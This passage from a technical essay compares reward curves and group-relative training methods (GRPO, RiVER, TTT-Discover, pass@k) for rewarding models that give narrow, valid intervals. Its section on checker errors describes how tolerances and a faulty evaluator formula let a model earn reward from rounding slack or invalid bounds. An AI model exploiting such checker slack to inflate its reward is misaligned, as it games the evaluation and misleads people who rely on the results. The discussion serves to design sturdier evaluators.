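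Narrower intervals can therefore be worth less. The interval [0.1, 0.6] settles the decision, while [−0.05, 0.05], which is a fifth as wide, leaves a regret of 0.025. In the drug example, the records of free choice alone put the drug's average effect on the recovery rate in [−0.06, 0.94]. This interval is twice as wide as [−0.2, 0.3] but leaves less than half the regret, 0.056. Kido notes that records like these always leave a width of exactly 1 (for outcomes between 0 and 1) and never exclude zero. A bonus based on width would give every such set of records the same score, though the regret ranges from 0 to 0.25 depending on where the interval lies.

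In another of Kido's examples, the value of narrowing changes within one question. Some people refuse to join a trial, and we know nothing about the effect on them. If a share q joins and the effect among them is 0.28, the effect on the whole population lies within 1 − q of 0.28q. With half the population in the trial, the interval is [−0.36, 0.64] and the regret is 0.23. With 70% it is [−0.10, 0.50] and the regret is 0.09. Once participation passes 78%, the interval excludes zero and the regret disappears, although the width is still 0.44. Reducing the width from 1 to 0.6 lowers regret by 0.36 per unit of width, reducing it from 0.6 to 0.44 lowers regret by 0.53 per unit, and reducing it further has no effect on regret. None of the five curves in the table has this shape.

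The calculation also depends on the decision maker's options and goals. In an earlier working paper on diversified policies, Manski recommended treating only part of the population, partly because the results can then guide later choices. A service that must treat everybody or nobody faces a worst-case regret of 0.2 on [−0.2, 0.3], rather than the 0.12 possible with partial treatment. If it cares only about the guaranteed outcome, it treats nobody whenever L is negative, and lowering U has no value to it. Using squared regret also changes the choice. With sampling error in the data, *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that the best rule under that criterion always treats a fraction of the population, however narrow the interval.

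The strongest objection to this argument is that an evaluator may not know how people will use the interval. No treatment decision depends on the autocorrelation constant C, for example. Even for a drug, a hospital and an insurer may face different costs and so require different effects before treatment is worthwhile. If treatment is worthwhile only when the effect exceeds 0.35, then [−0.05, 0.05] rules it out and [0.1, 0.6] leaves a regret of 0.125, which reverses the earlier ranking.

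The same is true of the share of patients the drug helps. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) studies decisions in which treatment helps some people and may leave the others worse off, so it is worthwhile when the share who benefit exceeds a cut-off. If the service must treat everybody or nobody, it minimizes worst-case regret by treating when the midpoint of the interval is above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.35, the interval [0.28, 0.49] leads to treatment because its midpoint is 0.385. If the interval is narrowed to [0.28, 0.34], treatment would be a mistake because the whole interval is below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.25, both intervals lead to treatment without any regret, so the extra narrowing doesn't improve the decision.

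For an interval of width w with the cut-off x above its lower end, the regret is x(w − x)/w. This is largest when the cut-off is in the middle, where it equals w/4. Because this maximum is proportional to the width, an evaluator who does not know the cut-off and fears the worst case has a reason to choose a linear bonus. If cut-offs are spread evenly over a range of length 1 that includes the interval, the average regret is w²/6, because a narrower interval contains fewer of the cut-offs and has less regret on average for each one it contains. For widths of 0.49, 0.21 and 0.06, this average is 0.040, 0.0074 and 0.0006. Narrowing from 0.21 to 0.06 therefore reduces the average regret by 0.21 times as much as narrowing from 0.49 to 0.21, the same ratio as on the squared-width curve.

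Cut-offs are probably not spread evenly, and if most of them lie in the last stretch that an interval rules out, ruling out that stretch is worth more. But not knowing how the interval will be used supports a linear or flatter curve. A steeper curve, whether logarithmic or reciprocal, needs another justification, such as the difficulty of the later steps or the needs of training.

### Charging for width when intervals can miss

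If nobody checks validity, rewarding narrowness encourages people to claim too much. Manski describes this among scientists, whose profession rewards strong new findings and so tempts them to use assumptions they cannot defend. Forecasters have a standard remedy, the *interval score*, which Robert Winkler introduced in 1972. It is a penalty, so lower is better:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

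Here α is the share of outcomes the interval may miss, so for a 95% interval α is 0.05 and the multiplier is 40. Suppose one forecaster says tomorrow's temperature will be between 10 and 16 degrees and another says between 8 and 18. If the temperature is 14, the forecasts score 6 and 10. If it is 17, the narrower forecast misses by one degree and scores 6 + 40 = 46, while the wider one still scores 10.

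With this multiplier, forecasters do best by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the upper end by 0.01 always loses the forecaster 0.01, but it saves 0.40 if the temperature ends up above that end. Raising it is therefore worthwhile until the chance of the temperature ending up above it falls to 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same holds at the lower end, so the forecaster should leave a 2.5% chance outside each end, which gives a 95% interval.

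Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, give a reason to penalize width linearly. Among the usual scores that reward honest reporting of such intervals, Winkler's is the only one, apart from rescaling, that penalizes misses on both sides equally and does not change when the zero of the measurement scale shifts. They also show that for realistic families of distributions, no score can make the *shortest* 95% interval the forecaster's unique best report.

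But the evaluator can't calculate the score without the outcome. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (Hofer and Held, 2022) applies the score to estimates of a proportion, with the true value in place of the outcome. It compares eleven statistical methods by calculating each one's average score over all possible samples, for every assumed true proportion from 0 to 1. The commonly taught Wald method does worst. When none of ten people in a sample has a disease, it gives the zero-width interval [0, 0]. If the true rate is 5%, that interval scores 40 × 0.05 = 2, while the wider [0, 0.28] from the Wilson method scores 0.28. This approach works for comparing methods on assumed proportions, but it could not score a submitted interval for the drug question, because nobody will ever observe the true share.

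Older scores from decision theory subtract a penalty for length and add a fixed reward if the interval contains the true value, with no partial credit for near misses. *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation* (Casella, Hwang and Robert, 1993) showed that this can lead to absurd intervals. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per unit of length, the reward is 1, and the true value has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution given the data. Lengthening the interval then raises the expected score as long as each extra unit of length adds more than 0.1 to the probability of containing the true value.

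With a standard deviation of 1, the best interval has length 3.3 and a 90% chance of containing the truth. With a standard deviation of 3, the length rises to 4.5 but the chance falls to 55%. With a standard deviation of 4, even a unit of length at the centre adds slightly less than 0.1 to the probability. So although the data are noisier, the best interval shrinks to a single point, which is almost certainly wrong.

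*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) describes the remedy Casella and colleagues proposed as a penalty that levels off as the interval widens and never exceeds the reward for containing the truth. For example, a penalty of w/(w + 10) for an interval of length w also starts at 0.1 per unit but never reaches 1. With a standard deviation of 10, an interval of length 39 has a penalty of 0.80 and a 95% probability of containing the truth, so it scores 0.15 on average. A point scores 0, so shrinking the interval to a point no longer improves the average score.

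Kabaila (2012), in *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation*, found that dividing the length by the population standard deviation before penalizing it also fixes the problem, giving back the ordinary textbook interval. Yet he advised against combining length and coverage in one linear score. He preferred to require a minimum probability of containing the truth and then make the interval as short as possible on average. Owen explains that the combined score is awkward because statisticians haven't agreed on how much extra width is worth one percentage point of coverage, and choosing a rate in effect sets the coverage, which is how it fell from 90% to 55% above.

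A checker that rejects invalid intervals strictly enforces Kabaila's requirement. A valid interval contains the true value, so the miss term in Winkler's score is zero and only the width remains. The evaluator no longer needs to know the outcome or decide how to weigh misses against width, and a model can't gain by collapsing its interval to a point unless it can prove that the point is the answer. The argument for a linear penalty on width also no longer applies, because it relied on weighing width against misses.

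Part of the paradox remains, because a valid but wide interval can earn less than an invalid one if invalid answers earn 0 and the penalty for width has no limit. With the standard method's width of 0.21 as the reference, the bonus for [0, 0.49] was −1.33, so a model that could prove no narrower interval would score higher by submitting an invalid answer. A bounded penalty prevents this, provided that every valid interval still earns more than an invalid one. ThetaEvolve, Wang and colleagues' system for training small models on open problems, follows this ordering by giving invalid solutions −0.1 and valid ones between 0 and 3.

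### Curves used to train models on open problems

The training experiments closest to our question reward bounds on mathematical constants, not the widths of intervals. But if the lower bound is fixed, lowering the upper bound by 0.01 also narrows the interval by 0.01.

For some tasks, Wang and colleagues use the raw score as the reward. For others, they stretch it. When lower scores s are better, the formula is

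reward = 3 × [(U − s)/(U − L)]^α

where U and L are a high and a low score that the experimenters pick by hand, not the ends of an interval. Scores above U earn 0 and scores below L earn 3. With α = 1 the reward is linear between them, and a larger α makes it steeper near L. On a related task, where higher is better and scores stay between about 0.90 and 0.96, they set the range to 0.91–0.96 with α = 1. This multiplies every difference within the range by 60.

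They compared settings only on the third autocorrelation inequality. It resembles the problem of the constant C, except that the function may take negative values and the ratio uses the largest absolute value of the autoconvolution. The starting program scored 3.1586, and lower is better. The table gives the mean and best result over three runs for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The untrained models also searched for improvements, but without reinforcement learning.

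| Model | Training | U | L | α | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | None | – | – | – | 1.6766 | 1.6123 |
| 1.5 billion | Steep reward | 3.2 | 1.4557 | 3 | 1.6535 | 1.6231 |
| 1.5 billion | Linear reward | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.6412 | 1.6053 |
| 8 billion | None | – | – | – | 1.5491 | 1.5084 |
| 8 billion | Steep reward | 3.2 | 1.4557 | 3 | 1.5210 | 1.4930 |

The steep reward improved the larger model's mean and best run. For the smaller model, it improved the mean but gave a worse best run than no training, while the linear reward improved both. The untrained models searched for longer than the trained ones, with 600 steps against 200 for the smaller model and 100 against 65 for the larger one.

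Wang and colleagues suggest that the steep curve was too aggressive for the smaller model. After 20 steps, the larger model was already at 1.53 to 1.57, where the cubed reward rises fast, while the smaller one was at 1.8 to 2.0 and never got below 1.60. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because U, L and α all changed together. The two rewards were also fairly similar in the smaller model's range. Going from 2.0 to 1.8 earned 0.57 on the cubed curve and 0.60 on the linear one, and going from 1.8 to 1.6 earned 0.76 and 0.60. With three runs per setting and no linear run for the larger model, these results are weak evidence about curvature in general.

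They recommend running the search without training first, then using the scores it produces to choose the range and the power. If there is no budget for that, they recommend α = 1 and a narrow range. However, a narrow range can leave some improvements unrewarded. The larger model's best result, 1.4930, is below the 1.5 used as L in the linear setting, so that setting would have given no extra reward for the last 0.007. A later section discusses how such caps affect a model's decision to stop.

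Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CURIO*, train models on seven discovery tasks with an added bonus for exploring unusual directions, and they list how each task's raw score r becomes a reward:

| Task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum-overlap constant (lower is better) | 1/(10⁻⁸ + r) |
| First autocorrelation constant (lower) | 1/(10⁻⁸ + r) |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (lower) | 1/(10⁻⁸ + r) |
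| Second autocorrelation constant (higher) | r |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher) | r |
| Determinant of a 29 × 29 matrix of +1s and −1s (higher) | r |
| Third autocorrelation constant (lower) | 3 × [(3.2 − r)/(3.2 − 1.4557)]³ |

The last formula has the same constants as Wang and colleagues' steep setting. Feng and colleagues chose this formula because scores on that task vary widely early in a run, and cubing concentrates differences in reward near the target. They compared training methods under these rewards but didn't compare the rewards themselves, so their results don't show which curve works best.

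On the first autocorrelation constant, a reciprocal reward is almost flat, even though it looks steep in the first table of this section. AlphaEvolve's improvement of the upper bound from 1.5098 to 1.5032 raises 1/r from 0.6623 to 0.6652, or by 0.44%. (The 10⁻⁸ in the formula only prevents division by zero.) The increase is small because r is the bound itself, not the width of an interval, and the bound is far from zero. If we subtract the old lower bound of 1.28 first, so that r becomes a width, the same improvement raises the reciprocal by 3%. If we subtract 1.5030, the target that Feng and colleagues give the model, the reciprocal becomes 34 times as large. But that target was not a proven limit, and the current record of 1.502745 is below it. The reciprocal of the distance would then be negative, so the best bound found so far would earn the lowest reward.

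A 0.44% rise in reward can still guide training if the method compares answers with one another and rescales the differences, as the method Feng and colleagues build on does. Rescaling makes the overall size of the rewards hardly matter, leaving only the shape of the reward curve important. For r between 1.5032 and 1.5098, 1/r is practically a straight line, so the reciprocal reward behaves like a linear one.

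### Errors in the checker

On the circle-packing task, the score is the sum of the radii of 26 circles that must fit in a unit square without overlapping. Computers round numbers, so many checkers allow a small tolerance. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, accepts overlaps of up to 10⁻⁶, and ShinkaEvolve, a similar system, up to 10⁻⁷. AlphaEvolve accepts none. Feng and colleagues use a tolerance of 10⁻¹².

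These tiny tolerances matter because the improvements are tiny too. Under a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, we can enlarge every radius in a correct packing by half of 10⁻⁶. Touching circles then overlap by exactly the permitted amount, and the sum of the radii grows by 0.000013 without any new idea. The best run of Wang and colleagues under this rule scored 2.6359857, only 0.000003 more than ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598283. They therefore treat the strict problem as a separate task and shrink the circles until the packing is correct without any tolerance. Their strict result, 2.63598308, is still slightly higher than ShinkaEvolve's.

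A steeper bonus rewards such slack more. Suppose a checker for intervals lets a model cut 10⁻⁶ from the width without justification. A linear bonus increases by 10⁻⁶ at any width. A reciprocal bonus increases by 0.0003 at width 0.06, 1 at width 0.001, and about 11,000 at width 0.00001. A logarithmic bonus increases by 0.00002, 0.001 and 0.1 at the same widths. When the sharp width is zero, as it is for C, a model that gets close enough could earn more reward from rounding errors than from all its preceding mathematical work.

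A checker can also contain a mistake. For the third autocorrelation inequality, the evaluator should take the absolute value of every total in the autoconvolution and then pick the largest. AlphaEvolve's published code picks the largest total first and then takes its absolute value, so it misses large negative totals. For example, a function with two steps of heights 3 and −2 has totals of 9, −12 and 4, and its heights sum to 1. The correct ratio is 4 × 12 = 48, but the faulty formula gives 4 × 9 = 36.

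Wang and colleagues found the mistake and corrected it in their own checker. Under the correct formula, the functions behind AlphaEvolve's reported bound of 1.4557 and the earlier bound of 1.4581 both score substantially higher, so neither bound holds. The search program had minimized the formula it was given and had not tampered with anything. Wang and colleagues also keep their evaluator in a file that the model's programs cannot change, which prevents tampering but not this kind of error.

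The wrong number, 1.4557, remained in use as a reference. Wang and colleagues kept it as L in their steep reward, reasoning that the faulty formula never gives a higher value than the correct one. Feng and colleagues also use it as their target, although their scorer takes the absolute values correctly. On this cubed curve, an error of 0.01 in the checker changes the reward by 0.05 near 1.4557 but only 0.008 near 2.5, so a mistake can raise the reward most where a new record would be.

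An interval checker can remove the slack as Wang and colleagues did with the circles. It moves each end outwards by at least the tolerance, confirms that the wider interval is valid without any tolerance, and calculates the bonus from the wider interval. Catching an error in the formula itself requires a second checker, written separately from the mathematical statement of the problem.

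## Comparing a model's answers with one another

The curves in the last section turn each width into a reward separately. Many training methods then compare the rewards of several answers to the same question, which changes how much each answer counts. These methods work without the narrowest possible width, because the evaluator only has to find which of the model's own answers are narrower.

### Group-relative training

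Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in 2024. The model answers one question several times, and a program scores each answer. An answer's *advantage* is its distance above or below the group's average score, in standard deviations:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect. As Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*, the group average provides an estimate of the expected score, so GRPO doesn't need a second network to learn it. GRPO also limits how far one update can shift an answer's probability and penalizes the model for drifting from its starting version.

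If all the answers are valid and the bonus is linear, the choice of reference width doesn't affect the advantages either, because changing it adds the same amount to every reward or multiplies them all by the same factor.

The model learns nothing from a group of answers that all score the same, because every advantage is then zero. Rewarding narrower intervals makes this less common. Suppose a model answers the drug question with [0.28, 0.49] three quarters of the time, with [0.28, 0.34] one time in eight, and with an invalid interval one time in eight. If the reward depends only on validity, there is a 34% chance that all eight answers in a group score the same. If it also depends on width, the chance is 10%.

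A typical group of eight answers from this model has six intervals of width 0.21, one of width 0.06 and one that is invalid. With a reward of 1 − w for a valid interval of width w and 0 for an invalid one, the rewards are 0.79 six times, 0.94 and 0. Their average is 0.71 and their standard deviation is 0.273. Each of the six repeated answers gets an advantage of 0.29, the narrowest gets 0.84, and the invalid one gets −2.60. The six together get 1.76, so training reinforces the interval the model already gives most of the time about twice as much as the better one.

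The invalid answer causes this by pulling the average down so far that an ordinary answer scores above it. If the invalid answer had also been an interval of width 0.21, the seven repeated answers would each get −0.38 and the narrowest would get 2.65. The problem should therefore shrink as the model learns to avoid invalid answers, as long as it still sometimes produces the narrow interval. A steeper bonus curve also helps. With a bonus of 1/w and the invalid answer back in the group, the repeated answers each get −0.20 and the narrowest gets 2.48.

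No curve can reward an interval that the model did not produce. If the model finds [0.28, 0.34] only once in a hundred attempts, 92% of groups of eight will not contain it. In those groups, training can only teach the model to prefer [0.28, 0.49] to invalid answers. A group of 64 contains the narrow interval 47% of the time. If the model withholds the same tighter bound from every answer in a group, comparing the answers can't reveal this either. A later section covers this problem.

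### RiVER

Lin and colleagues call the effect of the six repeated answers *frequency dominance*, meaning that a mediocre strategy that appears many times can receive more total reinforcement than a better one that appears once. They designed a reward called RiVER (for "ranking-induced verifiable") to prevent it.

RiVER also addresses *scale dominance*. In its experiments, each answer is a program that is run on several hidden test cases, and the simplest reward is the program's average score across them. A test case on which scores differ by thousands of points then outweighs one on which they differ by tens. Raw interval widths would cause the same problem if one question asked for both a share and a cost in dollars.

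RiVER replaces the scores on each test case with ranks. With G answers in the group, an answer of rank r gets

- −1 if it is invalid
- 1 if it is valid and has rank 1
- (G − 1 − r)/(G − 3) − 0.5 otherwise, after raising the fraction to 0 if it is negative and lowering it to 1 if it is above 1

Tied answers all receive the average of the places they occupy as their rank. In our group, the narrowest interval is first and gets a reward of 1. The six repeated answers occupy places 2 to 7, so each has rank 4.5 and gets (7 − 4.5)/5 − 0.5 = 0. The invalid answer gets −1. If there are several test cases, RiVER averages these rewards over them. It uses the result as the advantage, without subtracting the group average or dividing by the standard deviation.

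The rule for ties would matter a lot for intervals, since different attempts often reach the same bound. If two answers tie for narrowest at width 0.06, they share rank 1.5 and get 0.5 each instead of the winner's reward. If all eight have width 0.06, they all get 0 and the model stops changing. This is harmless if 0.06 is the narrowest possible width, but eight answers of width 0.21 would also get 0, even though narrower intervals are possible.

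The training tasks came from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, programming competitions in which entrants look for good solutions to problems whose best solution is usually unknown. Lin and colleagues trained on 12 of 16 contests, dropping 4 that did not suit their set-up. For each task, the model wrote groups of 16 programs, which were run on 10 hidden test cases. The model was never given a reference solution.

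They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, and compared RiVER with five other rewards. They then tested the models on contests outside the training set and on three sets of ordinary programming problems, where a program either passes all the tests or fails. The table gives the contest rating, where higher is better, and the average percentage of ordinary problems solved.

| Reward | Qwen rating | Qwen, problems solved | GLM rating | GLM, problems solved |
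|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 845 | 48.6 | 805 | 42.8 |
| Average raw score | 903 | 48.7 | 886 | 44.7 |
| Raw score, risk-sensitive weights | 904 | 48.8 | 916 | 44.2 |
| 1 for the highest raw score, 0 for the rest | 926 | 48.4 | 915 | 45.0 |
| Scores normalized on each test case | 935 | 48.2 | 929 | 44.7 |
| Ranks with evenly spaced rewards | 960 | 48.5 | 931 | 43.9 |
| RiVER | 987 | 51.0 | 962 | 46.2 |

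RiVER did best in every column. Evenly spaced ranks raised the rating by 57 and 45 points over raw scores, and RiVER's larger reward for the winner added another 27 and 31. For GLM, though, ranks beat scores normalized on each test case by only 2 points, so most of the gain over raw scores may come from comparing answers separately on each case, whether or not they are ranked.

Lin and colleagues conclude that models rewarded with raw scores learn skills that don't carry over to ordinary programming problems. Their results for Qwen support this, since each of the five other rewards changed the share of problems Qwen solved by less than half a point. But all five raised GLM's share by 1.1 to 2.2 points.

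Training also changed how the programs worked. On one task, a program had to divide points into groups and connect the points in each group using short connections. Before training, the best programs grouped points by their position in the input list and mostly ignored their locations. After training on raw scores, the model's program picked a starting point and added the points nearest to it. After training with RiVER, it added whichever point was nearest to the group so far, which made the groups more compact.

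### What ranks leave out

Ranks show which interval is narrowest but not by how much. If the best interval in our group had width 0.209 instead of 0.06, RiVER would still give it 1 and the six others 0. A reduction in width of 0.001 would get the same reward as a reduction of 0.15, so the model has no extra incentive to look for the narrower interval when it requires a much harder argument.

Ranks also cannot show whether the whole group is poor. If six intervals have width 0.95, one has width 0.90 and one is invalid, the rewards are again 0, 1 and −1, even though the narrowest valid interval is only a tenth narrower than the trivial one. Comparing each width with a fixed reference width would distinguish the two groups.

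Standard normalization has a similar weakness. In the group with seven intervals of width 0.21 and one narrower interval, the narrower one gets a normalized score of 2.65 whether its width is 0.209 or 0.06, because the standard deviation changes in proportion to the difference in reward. When a group has three or more different scores, normalization preserves some information about the gaps between them.

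### Training for the best answer

Group-relative training normally optimizes the average reward. For an open mathematical problem, though, only the best answer matters, because an evaluator who can check certificates can ask for a thousand intervals, discard the invalid ones and keep the narrowest.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time*, the source of an earlier record for the autocorrelation constant C, introduced TTT-Discover, a training method for this situation. The method trains a model on the single problem it is trying to solve and keeps the best solution found along the way. The paper illustrates the trouble with averages using GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. If the fastest known kernel takes 2,000 microseconds, getting down to 1,900 might require a breakthrough, but the two kernels would earn almost the same reward.

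TTT-Discover instead maximizes an *entropic objective*:

J = ln(average of e^(βR))

R is the reward and β, the strength, is a positive number. Because the exponential grows fast, high rewards dominate the average when β is large. Dividing J by β puts it back on the scale of the rewards. For our group of eight, J/β is close to the ordinary average, 0.71, when β is tiny. It rises to 0.82 when β is 10 and 0.92 when β is 100, and approaches the best reward, 0.94, as β grows further.

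Each answer's weight is proportional to e^(βR). At β = 10, this is e^7.9 ≈ 2,697 for an interval of width 0.21, e^9.4 ≈ 12,088 for the one of width 0.06, and e^0 = 1 for the invalid answer. The narrowest interval has 43% of the total weight, and the six of width 0.21 have 9.5% each. TTT-Discover calculates an answer's advantage by dividing its e^(βR) by the average e^(βR) of the other answers and subtracting 1. For the narrowest interval, this is 12,088/2,312 − 1 = 4.23.

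| Strength β | Weight of each 0.21 | Weight of the 0.06 | Advantage of each 0.21 | Advantage of the 0.06 | Advantage of the invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 18% | 0.07 | 0.52 | −0.80 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 43% | −0.26 | 4.23 | −1.00 |
| 14.7 | 6.6% | 60% | −0.50 | 9.58 | −1.00 |

Training still slightly encourages the six repeated answers at strength 2 but discourages them at strength 10, even though each is above the group's ordinary average.

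An evaluator can get much the same emphasis on narrow intervals from a steeper reward curve or a higher strength β, but using both may give one lucky answer nearly all the weight. With the logarithmic bonus ln(1/w), e^(βR) equals (1/w)^β, so at strength 1 the weights are the reciprocals of the widths.

### Setting the strength

A fixed strength that works early in training may be far too low later. Erdős' minimum overlap constant, another number that mathematicians have bounded from both sides, provides an example. In January 2026 the best known upper bound was 0.380924, and TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876. If the reward is 1/bound, this improvement raises it by 0.00033. At strength 2, the better solution would have only 1.0007 times the weight of the older one. Giving it twice the weight would require a strength of about 2,100, which early in training would let a few outliers dominate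 the update.

TTT-Discover therefore chooses β separately for each group. It raises β until the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights and equal weights, which measures how uneven the weights are, reaches ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The divergence would be the same if four of eight answers shared all the weight equally, so the method concentrates training about as much as ignoring half the group would. For our group, this gives the β of 14.7 in the table's last row.

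If the best interval had width 0.20 instead of 0.06, the method would set β ≈ 220 and the advantages would barely change. This makes tiny late improvements count, but in such a group the advantages in TTT-Discover, like those in RiVER, don't reflect how much narrower the best interval is. More generally, adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the advantages.

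### How well TTT-Discover works

The main experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each run had 50 training steps and cost around $500. Each step used 512 answers, in 8 groups of 64. Every group started from a solution the model had found earlier. The method chose these solutions by the best result each had led to so far, not the average, and gave a bonus to ones it had rarely tried.

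Besides the two mathematical records, TTT-Discover produced a kernel for one operation that took 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. It would also have won two past AtCoder contests, one of them by 567,062 points to 566,997. It did not beat the best human entries on a second kernel task, and its lower bound of 0.9591 on the second autocorrelation constant was weaker than AlphaEvolve's 0.9610. It matched the best known result for packing 26 circles.

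*Learning to Discover at Test Time* reran the H100 kernel task with some parts of the method changed, to find out which parts mattered. All the runs had the same number of attempts.

| Training objective | Starting solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adjusted strength | Chosen by best result | 1,203 |
| Entropic, strength 2 | Chosen by best result | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Chosen by best result | 1,986 |
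| No training | Chosen by best result | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adjusted strength | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | Always from scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

When the model had earlier solutions to build on, training for the average reward barely helped, while the entropic objective cut the time by more than 40%. Without earlier solutions, all the objectives did badly. These are single runs on one task, and according to the paper, more tuning might have improved the weaker versions. But they suggest that changing only the reward may help little if the model has to start every interval from scratch.

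Liu and colleagues, whose memory method set the current record for C, also ran TTT-Discover's search without training. With gpt-oss-120b, the upper bound on C was 1.505966 without training, compared with the 1.50287 that TTT-Discover had reported with training. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, training made no useful difference to the bound, which was 1.505242 without it and 1.50525 with it, but it did improve results on the other two problems in the comparison. The trained results came from the original experiments, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of these differences.

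Favouring the best answer so strongly can also make a model abandon weak ideas that might have led to better answers. To counter this, Feng and colleagues' CURIO adds its bonus for unusual directions to TTT-Discover. With the bonus, the average result over three runs improved on five of six mathematical tasks.

### Why the entropic approach did worse in RiVER's tests

The risk-sensitive reward in RiVER's comparison belongs to the same family as TTT-Discover's objective, and Lin and colleagues cite TTT-Discover as one of its sources. That reward scored 83 rating points below RiVER with Qwen and 46 below with GLM. This doesn't show that ranks are better for finding a record.

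RiVER's tests measured how well a model handles new problems after training on twelve others. TTT-Discover trains on the problem it has to solve and needs to succeed only once. A method that makes most answers worse and a few much better could therefore work well for TTT-Discover despite doing badly in RiVER's tests. The risk-sensitive reward also used raw scores combined across test cases, so it kept the scale dominance that RiVER removes. A fairer comparison would give exponential weights to scores normalized on each test case.

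Whether to favor consistently decent intervals or occasional excellent ones depends on how the evaluator will use the model. A model that gives a hospital one interval per question has to do well on the first attempt. If the evaluator can collect many attempts and check them all, occasional excellent intervals are worth more.

### The best of k answers

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) lets the evaluator choose a point between these two cases. It maximizes the expected highest reward among k independent answers. With k = 1 this is the ordinary average reward, and larger k puts more emphasis on the best answers.

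Training on the best of four does not require groups of exactly four. From a group of eight, we can form 70 sets of four and average the best reward over all of them. The top-ranked answer has the best reward in 35 of these sets, the second in 20, the third in 10, the fourth in 4 and the fifth in 1. Dividing these counts by 70 gives the weights of the five rewards, and the bottom three answers get no weight. For our group, the estimated best of four is 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.79 = 0.865.

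One version of the method credits each answer with how much removing it would lower the best reward in a set, averaged over all sets. The interval of width 0.06 is in 35 of the 70 sets, and removing it lowers the best reward in each of them from 0.94 to 0.79, so its credit is 0.15 × 35/70 = 0.075. The other answers get zero because removing any of them leaves an equally good or better one in the set. Unlike ranks, these credits reflect the size of the improvement. If the best interval had width 0.20 instead, its credit would be only 0.005. Standardizing the credits afterwards would remove the information about the size of the improvement.

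The choice of k matters here. With k = 2, one of the repeated intervals is sometimes paired with the invalid answer and gets credit for being the pair's only valid answer. Each repeated interval then gets 0.028 and the narrowest interval gets 0.066, so the six repeated intervals together again get more than the narrowest one.

Walder and Karkhanis tested the method on problems with right or wrong answers. After ordinary training, Google's Gemma 2 model solved 22.2% of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt and 42.6% with sixteen. After training for the best of eight attempts (k = 8), it solved 20.7% with one attempt and 48.4% with sixteen. Meta's Llama 3.1 showed the same trade-off. Its score fell from 51.2% to 48.6% with one attempt and rose from 56.8% to 61.9% with sixteen. They report that changing k during training can improve both figures.

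One of their toy problems resembles choosing an interval width. The model picks a number x with some random error. The reward is x² if x lies between 0 and 1, and zero if it is above 1. Aiming close to 1 earns more but risks overshooting, just as claiming a narrower interval earns more unless the claim is invalid. With a larger k, the best strategy is to aim closer to 1 and accept more failures. A model trained this way would probably submit more invalid intervals, which is fine if a checker removes them and someone is willing to fund the extra attempts.

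Picking the narrowest interval may still waste information. The overlap of two valid intervals is also valid, since every compatible value lies in both. Suppose six answers to the drug question are [0.28, 0.49], one is [0, 0.34] and one is invalid. The overlap of the valid answers is [0.28, 0.34], which is sharp. Only [0, 0.34] provides the upper end of that overlap, but it is the widest valid answer, so RiVER gives it −0.5 and each of the six repeated answers 0.2. Standard normalization, the entropic objective and the best-of-four credit also favour the six over it or give it nothing. An evaluator could instead credit each answer for how much it narrows the overlap of a set, as Walder and Karkhanis credit answers for raising the best reward. None of the training methods described here does this.

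### Where the records stand

Other systems have since beaten both of TTT-Discover's mathematical records. The minimum overlap constant comes from a puzzle that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The puzzle is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that, when each number in the second set is subtracted from each number in the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give each difference only once, so the lowest possible count is 1. The constant is the limit of this lowest count divided by n as n grows.

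*Erdős minimum overlap constant*, an online list of bounds, shows how small recent improvements have become. The upper bound fell from 0.5 in 1955 to 0.4 the following year, but only from 0.382002 to 0.380927 between 1996 and 2016. TTT-Discover's 0.380876 was beaten within months. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit and discuss solutions and build on one another's work. By May 2026 agents there had reached 0.380871, and SimpleTES, a separate search system, then reached 0.380868. The lowest upper bound is now 0.380862, which Liu and colleagues reached in October.

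Bianchi and colleagues report that the agents lowered TTT-Discover's bound on C from 1.5028629 to 1.5028609. Liu and colleagues then lowered it to 1.502745. The memory method behind both current records leaves the model's parameters unchanged and used 83 to 85% less computation than TTT-Discover in their tests. Reinforcement learning was therefore not necessary to improve on TTT-Discover's results, whether or not the entropic objective has merit.

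As with C, the lower end of the Erdős interval has moved further than the upper end. Kim and Pilanci raised the lower bound from 0.379005 to 0.37912, an increase of 0.000115. All the improvements to the upper bound since 2016 total 0.000065. The constant now lies in [0.37912, 0.380862], an interval of width 0.0017.

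## Why a model may stop at a good-enough interval

Every reward described so far applies to intervals the model has already found. Their width depends partly on how long the model searched, and searching takes effort. A model that trades the bonus off against that effort stops once the next unit of work would add too little bonus to justify it, even if a narrower interval is within reach.

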